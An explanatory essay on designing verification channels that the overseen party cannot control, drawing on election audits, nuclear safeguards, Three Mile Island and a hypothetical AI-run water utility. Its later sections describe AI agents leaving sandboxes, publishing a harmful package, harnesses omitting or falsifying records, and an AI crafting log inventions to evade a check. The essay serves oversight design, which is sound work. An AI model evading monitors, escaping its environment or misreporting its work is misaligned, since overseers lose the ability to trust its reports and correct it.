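Counting every paper ballot by hand is slow, so a *risk-limiting audit* examines a random sample and keeps sampling until there is strong evidence that the reported winner won. If that evidence never appears, the audit becomes a full hand count, whose result replaces the reported one. *Auditing Elections* defines the *risk limit* as the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. A limit of 10 per cent means that if the machines named the wrong winner, the audit has at least a 90 per cent chance of leading to a full count, not that one reported winner in ten is wrong.

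doc.surf's *Risk limiting audit* gives an example with 64,000 ballots, a margin of 8 per cent and a risk limit of 10 per cent. Suppose there are two candidates and every ballot has a valid vote. The machines report 34,560 votes for the winner and 29,440 for the loser, a difference of 5,120. Misreading a ballot for the loser as one for the winner changes the difference by two. For the reported winner not to have won, the machines must therefore have misread at least 2,560 ballots, or 4 per cent of the total.

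In a *ballot-comparison* audit, the scanner keeps a record of each ballot, with a number that lets officials find the paper. Officials finalize these records, then draw ballots at random, often by rolling dice in public, and compare each one with its record. If 4 per cent of the records are wrong, the chance that n randomly drawn ballots all match is 0.96ⁿ, which falls below 10 per cent at 57 ballots. So officials can stop if the first 57 all match. doc.surf gives an average of 80 ballots, probably because real audits have to allow for a few harmless mismatches.

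Some scanners keep only totals. Officials can then run a *ballot-polling* audit, in which they read randomly drawn ballots but have no individual records to compare them with. Each ballot provides a little evidence about whether the reported 54–46 split is correct or the contest was a tie. The likelihood ratio of the reported split to a tie is 0.54/0.50, or 1.08, for a vote for the reported winner and 0.46/0.50, or 0.92, for a vote for the loser. Officials multiply these ratios and can stop when the product reaches 10, which corresponds to a 10 per cent risk limit. If the reported split is correct, 100 ballots typically bring the product to only about 1.4, and it takes roughly 720 to reach 10, close to doc.surf's average of 700.

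Officials can also choose whole batches of 500 ballots and count every ballot in them by hand. In the same example, this takes 26 batches, or 13,000 ballots. All three methods check the election to the same standard, but the work differs more than a hundredfold because of how finely the scanners record and store their results.

The number of ballots an audit needs to check depends mainly on the margin, not on the size of the electorate. Stark (2023) estimates that a comparison audit of a statewide contest in California, with a 5 per cent risk limit, would need about 70 ballots if the reported results were accurate. By contrast, a comparison audit of the 64,000-ballot election would need about 4,500 if the margin were 0.1 per cent.

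All of this assumes that the paper ballots are genuine and complete. If someone replaces a box of ballots after the count to match a false total, the audit will confirm the false total. Officials therefore need sealed boxes, signed transfer records and a count of how many ballots there should be. The machines' individual records must also be final before officials draw the ballots. If the operator could edit those records after seeing which ballots were drawn, 57 perfect matches would prove very little.

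### Seals and instruments in someone else's nuclear plant

Most countries have promised not to make nuclear weapons, and they declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that none has gone missing. Unlike election officials, who usually control the building where the ballots are, the agency's inspectors have to work in plants that the inspected state owns, guards and supplies with electricity.

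The check begins with the state's own accounts. For each plant and period, inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Because of measurement error, the answer is almost never exactly zero. A large plant might separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used fuel, with a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent, or 80 kilograms. The agency treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. Even honest accounts can't show that such a plant hasn't lost a significant amount, so inspectors need evidence that doesn't come from weighing.

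Seals give inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency some independent evidence. In one long-used type, an inspector threads a wire through a container's lid and locks its ends inside a metal cap about the size of a large coin. The inside of each cap has its own pattern of marks, which the agency photographs before use. On a later visit, an inspector cuts the wire and takes the cap back to Vienna, where staff compare the marks with the photograph. Newer seals can be checked on the spot, and some record each time they open. A seal makes it hard to open a container without leaving evidence, though it doesn't prevent entry. It covers only the opening it closes, so inspectors also have to examine the rest of the container for cuts and fresh welds.

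A seal lets inspectors rely on an earlier measurement without repeating it. If they weighed the contents of a container in March and its seal is intact in September, the weight should still be right.

The agency uses cameras and radiation detectors to watch places where material has to move. It puts them in tamper-indicating housings, and newer devices digitally sign each image or reading as they record it, using a secret key inside the housing. If the plant's operator changes an image on its way to the inspectors, the signature no longer matches. As a simple planted test, inspectors can also hold a radioactive source of known strength in front of a detector and check that it gives the right reading.

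The state being inspected may also worry that a sealed foreign instrument is collecting military secrets. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, worked on this problem for seismic stations that the superpowers might place on each other's territory to detect nuclear tests. The host couldn't tell what a station was sending if the data were encrypted, but could forge the data if they were sent openly. A public-key signature solves most of the problem because the host can read each message and check its signature but can't produce a valid signature for a false message. However, Simmons also found that the signature could carry a small hidden message, so the host still had some reason for suspicion.

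A signature can't show that the scene in front of the camera is real, or that nobody has put shielding between a detector and the material. A signature check would not have caught the cotton at Xi'an. Inspectors therefore place different kinds of instrument on the same route, and visit to check that the room still matches the pictures.

### Dust from undeclared work

Seals, cameras and accounts cover the places a state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a large undeclared weapons programme, partly at sites close to declared ones. The agency then adopted *swipe sampling*, which can reveal work that does not appear in any record.

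An inspector wipes a surface with a clean cotton cloth from a kit the agency prepared, and seals the cloth in a bag. Laboratories outside the inspected state look for particles of uranium or plutonium, which may be only a thousandth of a millimetre across, and measure their isotopes. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5 per cent, and anything with 20 per cent or more counts as highly enriched. A particle's composition therefore shows what kind of processing it has been through. Handling uranium spreads huge numbers of these particles, and removing them all is very hard.

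In 2003 the agency asked about the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Iran acknowledged making parts there for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, but said it had never tested the centrifuges with nuclear material. Inspectors had also found that 1.9 kilograms of uranium gas was missing from imported cylinders. Iran suggested that the gas had leaked through faulty valves.

Iran at first refused to allow swipe samples at the workshop. When inspectors took them in August, they saw that Iran had substantially altered the building. The swipes still picked up particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that didn't match anything Iran had declared. In October, Iran admitted that it had used the missing 1.9 kilograms of uranium gas to test centrifuges at Kalaye.

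The explanation that a valve had leaked was hard to disprove from the accounts, because a small leak and a secret experiment leave the same gap in the stock. The dust showed which had happened, and renovating the building did not remove it.

The highly enriched particles were harder to interpret. Iran said they had arrived on imported second-hand centrifuge parts. The agency obtained swipes from Pakistani components for comparison, and in 2005 it concluded that the results tended, on balance, to support Iran's explanation for most of those particles. The swipes correctly revealed undeclared work, but it would probably have been wrong to conclude from them that Iran had made highly enriched uranium. The method also depends on access. Iran delayed the sampling for months, although the inspectors knew they had been refused.

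### The valve light at Three Mile Island

A status report can mislead without anyone trying to deceive. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, as designed. Seconds later, when the pressure had fallen, the control system cut the power that held the valve open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators wrongly took this to mean the valve had closed.

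The valve had stuck open. The light showed only whether the valve's opening mechanism had power, so it went out when the control system gave the command to close, whether or not the valve moved. As evidence about a stuck valve, the light therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, like a weekly report that always reads "all is well".

Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours, until the operators closed a second valve on the same line. By then the core was badly overheated, and about half of it eventually melted.

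The control room had other evidence that the valve was open. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the temperature in the pipe beyond the valve had reached 285°F (about 140°C). One of the plant's emergency procedures listed 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so the operators were used to high readings from that pipe. The shift supervisor also expected the pipe to stay hot for a while after the valve had opened normally. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were on a panel behind the main one.

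The operators misjudged the amount of water in the reactor for a similar reason. No instrument directly measured the water level over the core, so they relied on the level in a connected tank, the pressuriser, which normally rose and fell with the amount of water in the system. With the valve open, steam forming elsewhere pushed that level up while the reactor was losing water. The operators thought there was too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

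After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to show whether these valves were actually open or closed, using either a reliable position sensor or a measurement of flow in the pipe downstream. An overseer can ask of any status report what would have to happen in the world for the report to change.

| What the report measures | What could be wrong while the report looks right |
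|---|---|
| The controller sent a command to close | The command never arrived, or the valve stuck |
| The opening mechanism has no power | The valve stuck |
| The valve's stem is in the closed position | The part that blocks the flow has broken off the stem |
| Nothing is flowing through the pipe | Water is escaping somewhere else |
| Water covers the core | The level instrument itself has failed |

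Reports near the top are easier to produce, arrive sooner, and help an engineer locate a fault. Those near the bottom are closer to what the operators needed to know. Similarly, an AI agent's message that it has completed a task may mean only that it issued the commands. When an overseer must rely on a report from near the top, its wording should at least match what was measured. Labelling the light "power to valve" would have taken almost no effort and might have prompted someone to ask what position the valve was in.

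## Designing verification channels that the AI does not control

The weekly report to the invented city's water board has the same weakness as the valve light if "all districts safe" means only that the AI saw nothing wrong in its own log. To get a better report, the board can decide what it needs to know, look for evidence that would be hard to fake, and have someone other than the AI collect it. The city's figures are also invented, but some are based on a real warning system in Cincinnati.

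### Turning the report into claims someone can check

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposes that people settle four things about a claim before they look at the evidence: the policy it refers to, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "All districts safe" specifies none of these. A claim the board could check is "From Monday to Sunday, household taps in each of the ten districts had no *E. coli*, according to samples that the outside laboratory chose, collected and tested." (*E. coli* is a gut bacterium that indicates sewage.)

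Zhao allows three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. One reliable bad sample contradicts the claim. Fully supporting it would take evidence about every tap, so the board can only establish a limit on how much could be wrong. If the laboratory loses a week's samples, the verdict for that week is undecidable, and the board should not count it as clean.

Poli, Couleau and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Violations Measuring Compliance in Drinking Water Regulation*, similarly ask whether a water company reports data, whether it takes enough samples, and only then whether the samples meet the limits. A company that fails to report or sample may have no violations on record.

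The board settles on four claims:

| What the board needs to know | Evidence that is hard to fake | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| No sewage is reaching household taps | Randomly chosen taps have no *E. coli* | Bottles of tap water, tested by an outside laboratory |
| Enough chlorine reaches every district | Test strips change colour in residents' kitchens | Household tests |
| No sudden poison is coming in from the river | Mussels in the intake water stay open | Mussel monitor |
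| Nothing else in the water is making people ill | Stomach illness and complaints stay at their usual levels | Clinic data and an outside complaints line |

The easiest way to make randomly chosen taps test clean is to keep the water clean, which is what the board wants. The mussels have a narrower use because nobody has shown that they close in response to the bacteria in sewage.

Narrow tests can miss new kinds of harm. Bacterial tests would miss a pesticide, for example, so the plan also includes clinic data and complaints. A large simulation supports including them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) helped Cincinnati's waterworks build a warning system that combined water-quality sensors at 15 places, intruder alarms, customer complaints and health data such as emergency calls. EPA's *Water Security Initiative* (2014) evaluates 30 months of operation. No contamination occurred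 in that time, so EPA tested detection on a computer model with 2,015 simulated incidents and 17 contaminants.

| Channel | Simulated incidents detected | Cost over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Health data | 1,706 (85%) | $1.8 million |
| Customer complaints | 693 (34%) | $1.4 million |
| Water-quality sensors | 649 (32%) | $8.2 million |
| Intruder alarms | 425 (21%) | $2.2 million |
| At least one of these | 1,971 (98%) | $19.0 million, including sampling and response planning |

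The sensors could in principle react to all 17 contaminants, but the contaminated water often didn't reach any of them at a detectable concentration. Complaints could reveal only the six contaminants that people would notice by taste, smell or the like, but they revealed 97 per cent of the incidents involving those six. Health data could reveal 15 of the 17, though only after people had fallen ill. These results depend on EPA's assumptions about when people complain or seek treatment. Still, they suggest that an overseer with little money should start with complaints and health data, which can reveal problems nobody thought to test for.

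### Who draws the addresses and gets the results

Water companies have shown why the party being checked shouldn't control the sampling. Suppose a rule tolerates bacteria in up to 5 per cent of samples. A company with three bad samples out of 50 breaks the rule, but it can comply by taking ten more if they all come back clean. *Sampling out*, a study of more than 500 Massachusetts water systems between 1993 and 2003, found evidence that some took extra samples to avoid violations. Where companies sample matters too. UMass Amherst reports that after residents of Flint, Michigan, were exposed to dangerous levels of lead, EPA discouraged companies from sampling lower-risk homes.

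In the invented city, the laboratory therefore makes these choices. Each morning its staff roll dice to pick one address in each district from the post office's list rather than the AI's. A courier employed by the laboratory knocks without an appointment, fills a bottle and seals it with numbered tape. If nobody is home, the courier goes to the next address drawn. The resident signs a slip with the time and seal number, and the laboratory checks both when the bottle arrives.

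This produces ten samples a day, or 3,650 a year. Suppose sewage reaches half the Harbour's taps and the laboratory detects it in 80 per cent of contaminated bottles. Each day's sample then has a 40 per cent chance of revealing the problem, and the chance over a week is

1 − 0.6⁷ ≈ 97 per cent

On average, the courier collects the sample that reveals the contamination about two days after it starts, and the bacteria take roughly another day to grow in the laboratory. Under the AI's old schedule of one sample a fortnight, collecting that sample would take four weeks on average. Contamination is harder to find when it reaches fewer taps. If sewage reaches only a tenth of them, a week of samples has a 44 per cent chance of revealing it.

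The laboratory sends each bad result to the city's health officer, the board and the utility's engineers at the same time. Ontario did not require similar reporting before the Walkerton outbreak. According to the Walkerton Inquiry's *The Failure to Enact a Notification Regulation*, the government had known for years that laboratories should report unsafe results directly to the environment ministry and the local medical officer, but it only recommended this to towns. The public-sector union CUPE quotes the Inquiry's conclusion that direct reporting would have led to a boil-water advisory by 19 May at the latest and prevented hundreds of illnesses.

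The board withholds the addresses from the AI until the courier has left, and it withholds the strip readings, mussel data and planted tests for longer. The strips therefore work as holdout sensors. The drawback is that the AI could run the supply better if it knew where chlorine was low. The board could release the readings after a month, but the AI might then gradually learn which problems the strips miss.

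Even so, the AI may work out how the channel operates and do only enough to pass its checks. It might find the courier's route from traffic cameras or from a resident's message to the utility. The plan assumes that the AI knows the method, and keeps only each day's draw secret until it is too late to treat a single tap. There is evidence that surprise checks work on people. In Gujarat, they were part of a reform that cut false pollution reports by about 80 per cent. Nobody has tried the equivalent on an AI that runs a water supply, so the argument that it would work there rests on reasoning alone.

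### Planted tests and stored samples

The board can't know how many problems the laboratory misses unless it already knows that some samples are contaminated. Forensic laboratories have faced the same difficulty. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center slipped made-up cases into its analysts' ordinary work. Between 2015 and 2018 its quality division submitted 973 blind samples. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests. CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, reports that Houston aimed to submit test material equal to 5 per cent of each section's output in the previous year.

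For the water board, 5 per cent of 3,650 samples is about 183 a year. The health officer's staff put a harmless strain of *E. coli* in each of these bottles, give them ordinary labels and mix them in with the courier's. If the laboratory reports *E. coli* in 165 of the 183, its measured sensitivity is 90 per cent, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. With only twelve planted samples a year, the laboratory could catch them all and still have a true sensitivity as low as 78 per cent.

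Tests that staff recognise would make the laboratory look slightly better than it is. If staff recognised 6 per cent of the tests and always got those right, a measured sensitivity of 90 per cent would mean a sensitivity of about 89 per cent on the rest.

These bottles test the laboratory but not the courier, who might fill every bottle at the same petrol station. To test the courier, a volunteer household connects its kitchen tap once a month to a small tank of water containing the harmless bacteria. To test the complaints line, people phone in rehearsed reports of a bad smell in one district.

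The board can also test the AI's report. A technician lifts a chlorine sensor out of the Harbour's main and leaves it in unchlorinated water for an hour. If the weekly report mentions the drop after 12 of 20 such tests, the board has a rough estimate of how often the AI reports real drops. The tests would also expose a rule that replaces implausible readings almost at once. The technician's instructions must not go through the maintenance system, because the AI runs it.

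Only the health officer and a deputy know which tests are planted. They need to know so that nobody issues a boil-water notice by mistake, but they let the alarm run until somebody asks them for a decision, which also tests whether an alarm reaches them.

The laboratory keeps a sealed second bottle from one address in ten and stores it in another city, so that someone can later test it for metals and other stable chemicals. It also freezes the filters from its bacterial tests, which can later be searched for the genetic material of a microbe nobody was looking for.

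A water sample taken after people fall ill may come too late. In EPA's simulations of contaminants that cause illness only after a day or more, sampling found the contaminant in only 48 per cent of incidents, because the contaminated water had often left the pipes by then. Sampling found it more often when a sensor alarm had immediately triggered an automatic sampler. Ferreira-Rodríguez and colleagues describe mussel monitors that can trigger a sampler too, so the board installs one beside its mussels.

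### What each alarm triggers

The board agrees on its responses in advance, when nobody is under pressure to explain an alarm away.

| Alarm | What happens first | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* in one tap sample | A courier tests the chlorine at nearby taps within two hours | If chlorine is low, the health officer issues a boil-water notice. If it is normal, the laboratory takes more samples that day |
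| Six of the eight mussels close | The sampler fills bottles, and staff switch from river water to stored water | Staff reopen the intake after the laboratory has tested the bottles |
| Unusual illness or complaints in one district | The health officer calls the laboratory and the utility | Without a confirmed explanation, the laboratory takes extra samples |
| A channel sends no data for a day | Someone visits in person | The board records the gap as undecidable |

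The chlorine test in the first row matters because most positive tap samples will be false alarms. If 0.2 per cent of clean samples wrongly test positive, the laboratory will raise about seven false alarms a year, while real contamination occurs about once every two years. A first positive sample therefore has about a 6 per cent chance of indicating real contamination. Suppose nearby chlorine is low in 80 per cent of real cases and 2 per cent of false alarms. Low chlorine then raises the probability to about 73 per cent, and normal chlorine lowers it to about 1.4 per cent. The chlorine test takes two hours and would let the city avoid most unnecessary notices.

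The health officer can act before being certain. At Walkerton, the health unit issued its advisory on 21 May, two days before the results of its own water samples arrived (Walkerton Inquiry).

The phone call in the third row is based on Cincinnati's practice. Haas (2011) describes a health-data alarm that staff resolved in a 15-minute conference call. The waterworks reported nothing unusual in the area, and the group attributed the alarm to a heat wave. In the invented city, the AI would supply the waterworks' half of that conversation. The board therefore lets the AI offer an explanation, but the explanation can't cancel an alarm until someone confirms it with a source other than the AI. If the AI says that a crew was flushing the pipes, the health officer phones the crew.

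### A year of alarms and what they cost

Cincinnati's experience suggests how many alarms to expect. Over the 30 months, its system produced 3,417 invalid alerts and 84 valid ones. The valid alerts came from burst mains, unusual pumping, seasonal illness and similar causes, but none came from contaminated water. Faulty equipment caused 47 per cent of the invalid alerts, and normal variation in the data caused another 41 per cent. Repairs and better settings reduced invalid alerts from an average of 152 a month to 69.

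Too many alarms can make a channel useless. Because so many alerts were invalid, EPA did not expect staff to investigate every alert fully until mid-2009. Once invalid alerts had become less frequent, staff investigated more than 90 per cent of alerts in four of the last five months.

The volume of EPA's *Water Security Initiative* (2014) that covers the sensors reports that checking a routine alert took a median of 4.5 minutes, while full investigations took between two and just over three hours in drills. The sensor software detected only 69 per cent of the 49 incidents of unusual water quality that reviewers identified.

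For the invented city, the board uses Cincinnati's post-tuning rates for complaints and health data. It allows one false alarm a year from the mussels and assumes that 1 per cent of 5,200 household strips wrongly show low chlorine.

| Channel | False alarms a year | Hours to check each | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap samples | 7 | 3 | 22 |
| Household strips | 52 | 0.5 | 26 |
| Mussel monitor | 1 | 3 | 3 |
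| Complaints | 168 | 0.25 | 42 |
| Clinic data | 180 | 0.25 | 45 |
| Total | 408 | | 138 |

At $60 an hour, checking false alarms costs about $8,300 a year. At $50 a sample, the tap samples cost $182,500 and the planted samples about $9,000 more. With strips at $1 each, the yearly total is just over $205,000, excluding the mussels and the cost of setting up the other channels. The Water Research Foundation (2019) reports that the Cincinnati system cost nearly $12 million to build and costs $308,328 a year to run, with labour making up about half the running cost. EPA cautions that a pilot project costs more than a later copy would.

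The bigger difficulty is attention. With 408 false alarms a year and one real incident every two years, staff will get used to finding nothing. The board could respond more strongly when two channels raise an alarm in the same district within a day of each other, but this will also happen by chance. For complaints and clinic data, spread evenly over ten districts, the expected number of chance pairs is

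168 × (180 ÷ 3,650) × 2 ≈ 17 a year

The 3,650 is the number of district-days in a year, and the 2 allows for a day on either side. A utility can manage 17 extra rounds of sampling but not 17 boil-water notices. Alarms from three channels together are a much better reason to issue a notice. In EPA's simulations, three or more channels raised an alarm in half of the incidents, whereas in 30 months of real operation this happened once, and it was a false alarm.

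### Finding what the channels share

The board now has five channels, but they may depend on the same things. It draws up a table of what each one needs:

| Channel | Network | Supplier | AI model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap samples | Utility's | Outside laboratory | Model K counts bacterial colonies | Couriers, laboratory staff |
| Household strips | Utility's | Strip maker | Model K reads residents' photographs | Residents |
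| Mussel monitor | Utility's | Monitor maker | None | Utility's night staff |
| Complaints | Utility's | Call centre | Model K sorts the calls | Residents, call-centre staff |
| Clinic data | Health service's | Clinics | None | Doctors |

Four channels send their results over the utility's network, which the water AI helps to run. Model K, another company's AI, is used in three of them. The board deals with the network first because the water AI could use it to block the results from all four channels exactly when it had something to hide, whereas Model K might make the same mistake in three channels by accident.

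Suppose that over a week of contamination, the tap samples miss the problem 3 per cent of the time, the strips 20 per cent and the complaints 40 per cent. If they fail independently, all three miss it in 0.24 per cent of cases. A shared network that is down or compromised 2 per cent of the time raises this to 2.2 per cent. Giving each channel its own connection lowers the figure to 0.44 per cent, even if each connection is as unreliable as the shared network. The laboratory can phone the health officer, and the mussel monitor can have its own mobile connection.

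Separate connections can still fail from a shared cause. The remnants of Hurricane Ike cut electricity to 90 per cent of the Cincinnati waterworks' area for several days, and the warning system's backup batteries ran out. The invented laboratory's couriers therefore carry paper forms, which don't need power. The board would next replace Model K in the household tests with a printed colour card.

The last column covers a different objection, that the AI may influence the people in the channel. If the AI also sends the utility's service messages, it could tell Harbour residents that a temporary smell is harmless. Complaints would then fall even though nobody had tampered with the complaints line. This worry is realistic, since the manager at Walkerton twice reassured the health unit while people were falling ill. In the invented city, the health officer must approve any message about water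 quality, the laboratory rotates its couriers, and the utility may not give the laboratory other work. China's experience with monitoring firms supports the last rule, but we can only reason about whether such rules would hold against a persuasive AI.

### Adapting the plan to AI-run research

Suppose a company's AI agents run machine-learning experiments and report that a new training method reduces errors. The work is purely digital, so the company's research board can't check it by sampling something physical like water, but it can still ask what must have happened outside the report if the report is true.

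| Claim in the agents' report | Evidence that is hard to fake | Who records it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents ran the experiments they describe | The programs ran and the model received the requests | Logging software outside the agents' reach |
| The report includes the failed experiments | The number of jobs started matches the number reported | The system that allocates computers |
| The method works | Someone else gets the same result | The team that repeats the experiment |
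| The agents stayed within their permissions | No data went to unapproved addresses | A network recorder and outside companies |

Digital work may leave no physical trace that an overseer can use, but it requires computers to run programs and networks to carry data, and these can keep records. An agent can't run 200 experiments without starting the jobs. The records are much less useful for judging whether the agent interpreted the results sensibly. An agent that runs every experiment honestly but draws the wrong conclusion would pass a check of its records.

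### Records that the agents' own software does not write

An agent runs inside a *harness*, software that passes messages between the model and its tools and usually also writes the record of the run. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Records can be inaccurate without any deception. In 19 of 28 runs, one unmodified harness, SWE-agent, rejected replies it couldn't handle and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. Nothing in the records showed the gap.

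According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents use a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite. The paper recommends append-only storage that only the agent's runtime software can write to. This would stop tools from altering the log, but the runtime software could still write false entries.

Signatures have the same limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that each organisation sign the records of its own agents' actions, but adds that a signature commits the organisation to the record's accuracy without proving that the action happened. Dai and colleagues tested this with a harness that had a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before so that later edits show. They made the harness omit a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody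 had changed the record after the harness wrote it.

The remedy is to have separate loggers write a second record. Dai and colleagues placed one logger between the harness and the model and another where the harness starts programs and changes files. They then compared the loggers' record with the harness's own. Anything only in the loggers' record was an omission by the harness, and anything only in the harness's record was an invention or alteration.

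The researchers fixed the comparison rules before running 84 new tests with a model from another company. The comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations, and the check for inventions flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The check for omissions flagged 15 of them, all because SWE-agent had in fact dropped something. On an earlier set of records, the method found 109 of 115 alterations, but the original rules wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because of one harmless condition. The researchers reduced these false flags to one by adding exceptions after seeing the records, so the later test is better evidence.

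A trial with no false alarms in 84 records is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.5 per cent. If the research agents produced 100,000 records a year, that could mean as many as 3,500 false alarms. The research board would therefore need a much larger trial before it could set an alarm budget.

The researchers also gave an AI the rules and asked it to add inventions that the comparison would miss. It made 100 attempts in two rounds of 50. The original rules caught all 65 that used newly written text but none of the 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record. After the first round, the researchers made a one-line repair and told the AI about it. The repaired rules caught all 50 attempts in the second round. This is direct evidence that an AI that understands a channel can pass its checks while still adding inventions, although in this test it could no longer do so once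 the researchers had found and closed the gap.

A harness can also pass false data to both the model and the record. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues changed failing test results to passing ones before either received them. The message log contained the false results, but the program log had the real exit codes, which show whether a program succeeded, and these exposed all 11 falsifications. An overseer therefore needs both loggers, for much the same reason that nuclear inspectors put different instruments on the same route.

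The ledger's operator might be dishonest too. The model's provider keeps its own copy of every request, and in the final test all 708 copies matched the ledger exactly. A research board could ask the provider directly for such copies, though this check is weaker if the provider is also the company under review.

The experiments covered five harnesses and 14 coding tasks of at most seven minutes each. The comparison doesn't show whether a true record describes good research. It can also miss a change to a run's last tool output, because that output never goes back to the model.

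Overseers don't need AI to find omissions and alterations in such long records, because the comparison uses fixed rules. It did much better than readers who had only the harness's record. One AI reader flagged 49 per cent of altered records and 5 per cent of unaltered ones, while a panel of people flagged 37 per cent and 10 per cent respectively. The AI readers also overestimated the share of their evidence that came from anything other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. An overseer may still need AI to judge what the agents were trying to do, and planted tests are then the best available way to measure how much the AI misses.

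### One-way monitoring

A research board also needs to watch agents that may try to leave their test environment. Lu (November 2026) published a design for this in *Safe AI Evaluation*. The agents work in a sandbox, an isolated set of computers, inside a second boundary. The monitor and the stored evidence are between the sandbox and the outer boundary, where the agents can't change them.

The monitor copies the agents' actions and network traffic through a one-way channel. Its findings go to human evaluators or to approved safety controls. The agents never see the findings, so they can't use them to work out what the monitor checks for. This resembles withholding the strip readings from the water AI. As with any holdout sensor, the secrecy weakens if the company retrains its agents whenever the monitor finds something.

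Lu also proposes an independent verifier that checks whether a safety control works. For example, staff might run a planted test by trying to connect from the sandbox to the public internet. The verifier then checks whether the control blocked the connection, using a network recording that neither the agents nor the control can alter. This test would probably have revealed the open connection in the environment Anthropic used. It might have missed the route OpenAI's agents took, through an internal server they were allowed to use, because the direct connection could have been blocked while that route was open. The recorder therefore also has to capture whatever crosses the outer boundary.

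If the monitor stops working, the run must stop too. Stopping an agent can be hard because it may have delegated work to other agents or scheduled a program to start when the agent's signal ends. Lu's design keeps a protected list of everything each agent has started, so that a controller can cancel those tasks before stopping the agent.

Lu reports no tests of the design. Nobody has shown how often its monitor would miss an escape, how many false alarms it would raise, or whether agents would behave differently if they guessed it was there. Dai and colleagues' experiments support keeping evidence outside the agents' reach, but the case for the whole arrangement rests on reasoning alone. Zhao's method is also untested. Zhao suggests testing it by planting known violations, deleting some of the records, and counting how often auditors correctly answer "undecidable" instead of guessing. The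 research board could run that test in its first month.

### Repeating results and listening to outsiders

The board repeats some experiments to check their results. The agents first submit their code, data and results to storage they can't change, and the board then picks results at random to rerun. If 5 per cent of 1,000 reported results are false and a rerun always exposes them, 59 reruns give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the experiments cost about the same, the reruns add roughly 6 per cent to the computing bill. Honest results also vary between runs, so if one in 20 falls outside the agreed margin by chance, the board should expect about three false alarms among the 59.

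Running the same code again exposes invented numbers, but it repeats any bug in the code. So for perhaps ten of the 59, another team should write the experiment from its description, without seeing the agents' code. This takes more work, and some attempts will fail because the description is vague. The team may well use its own AI agents, preferably ones that haven't seen the original agents' explanations.

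Reruns don't reveal experiments that the agents left out. If the agents ran 340 and reported the best 200, every reported result might be repeatable and the overall picture still misleading. The system that allocates computers keeps its own count of jobs, so the board can ask for an explanation of the missing 140. Some will have crashed, but the board can check a few at random.

Outside parties can report what the agents did to them only if they know whom to tell. When PyPI removed Claude's harmful package, nobody connected it with Anthropic. A company could publish the network addresses its agents use, along with a phone number and email address that reach the research board without passing through the agents. Giving each agent its own account would also help. In an example that Zhao constructed, a firm's signed agent log lists three emails, but the mail server recorded four from the agent's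 account. People could also use that account, so the auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth. Published addresses won't help if an agent breaks into someone else's computer and works from there. Nobody has measured how many outsiders would report what they saw, but the board can get a first estimate by arranging to send a partner company odd but harmless traffic and seeing whether anyone there reports it.
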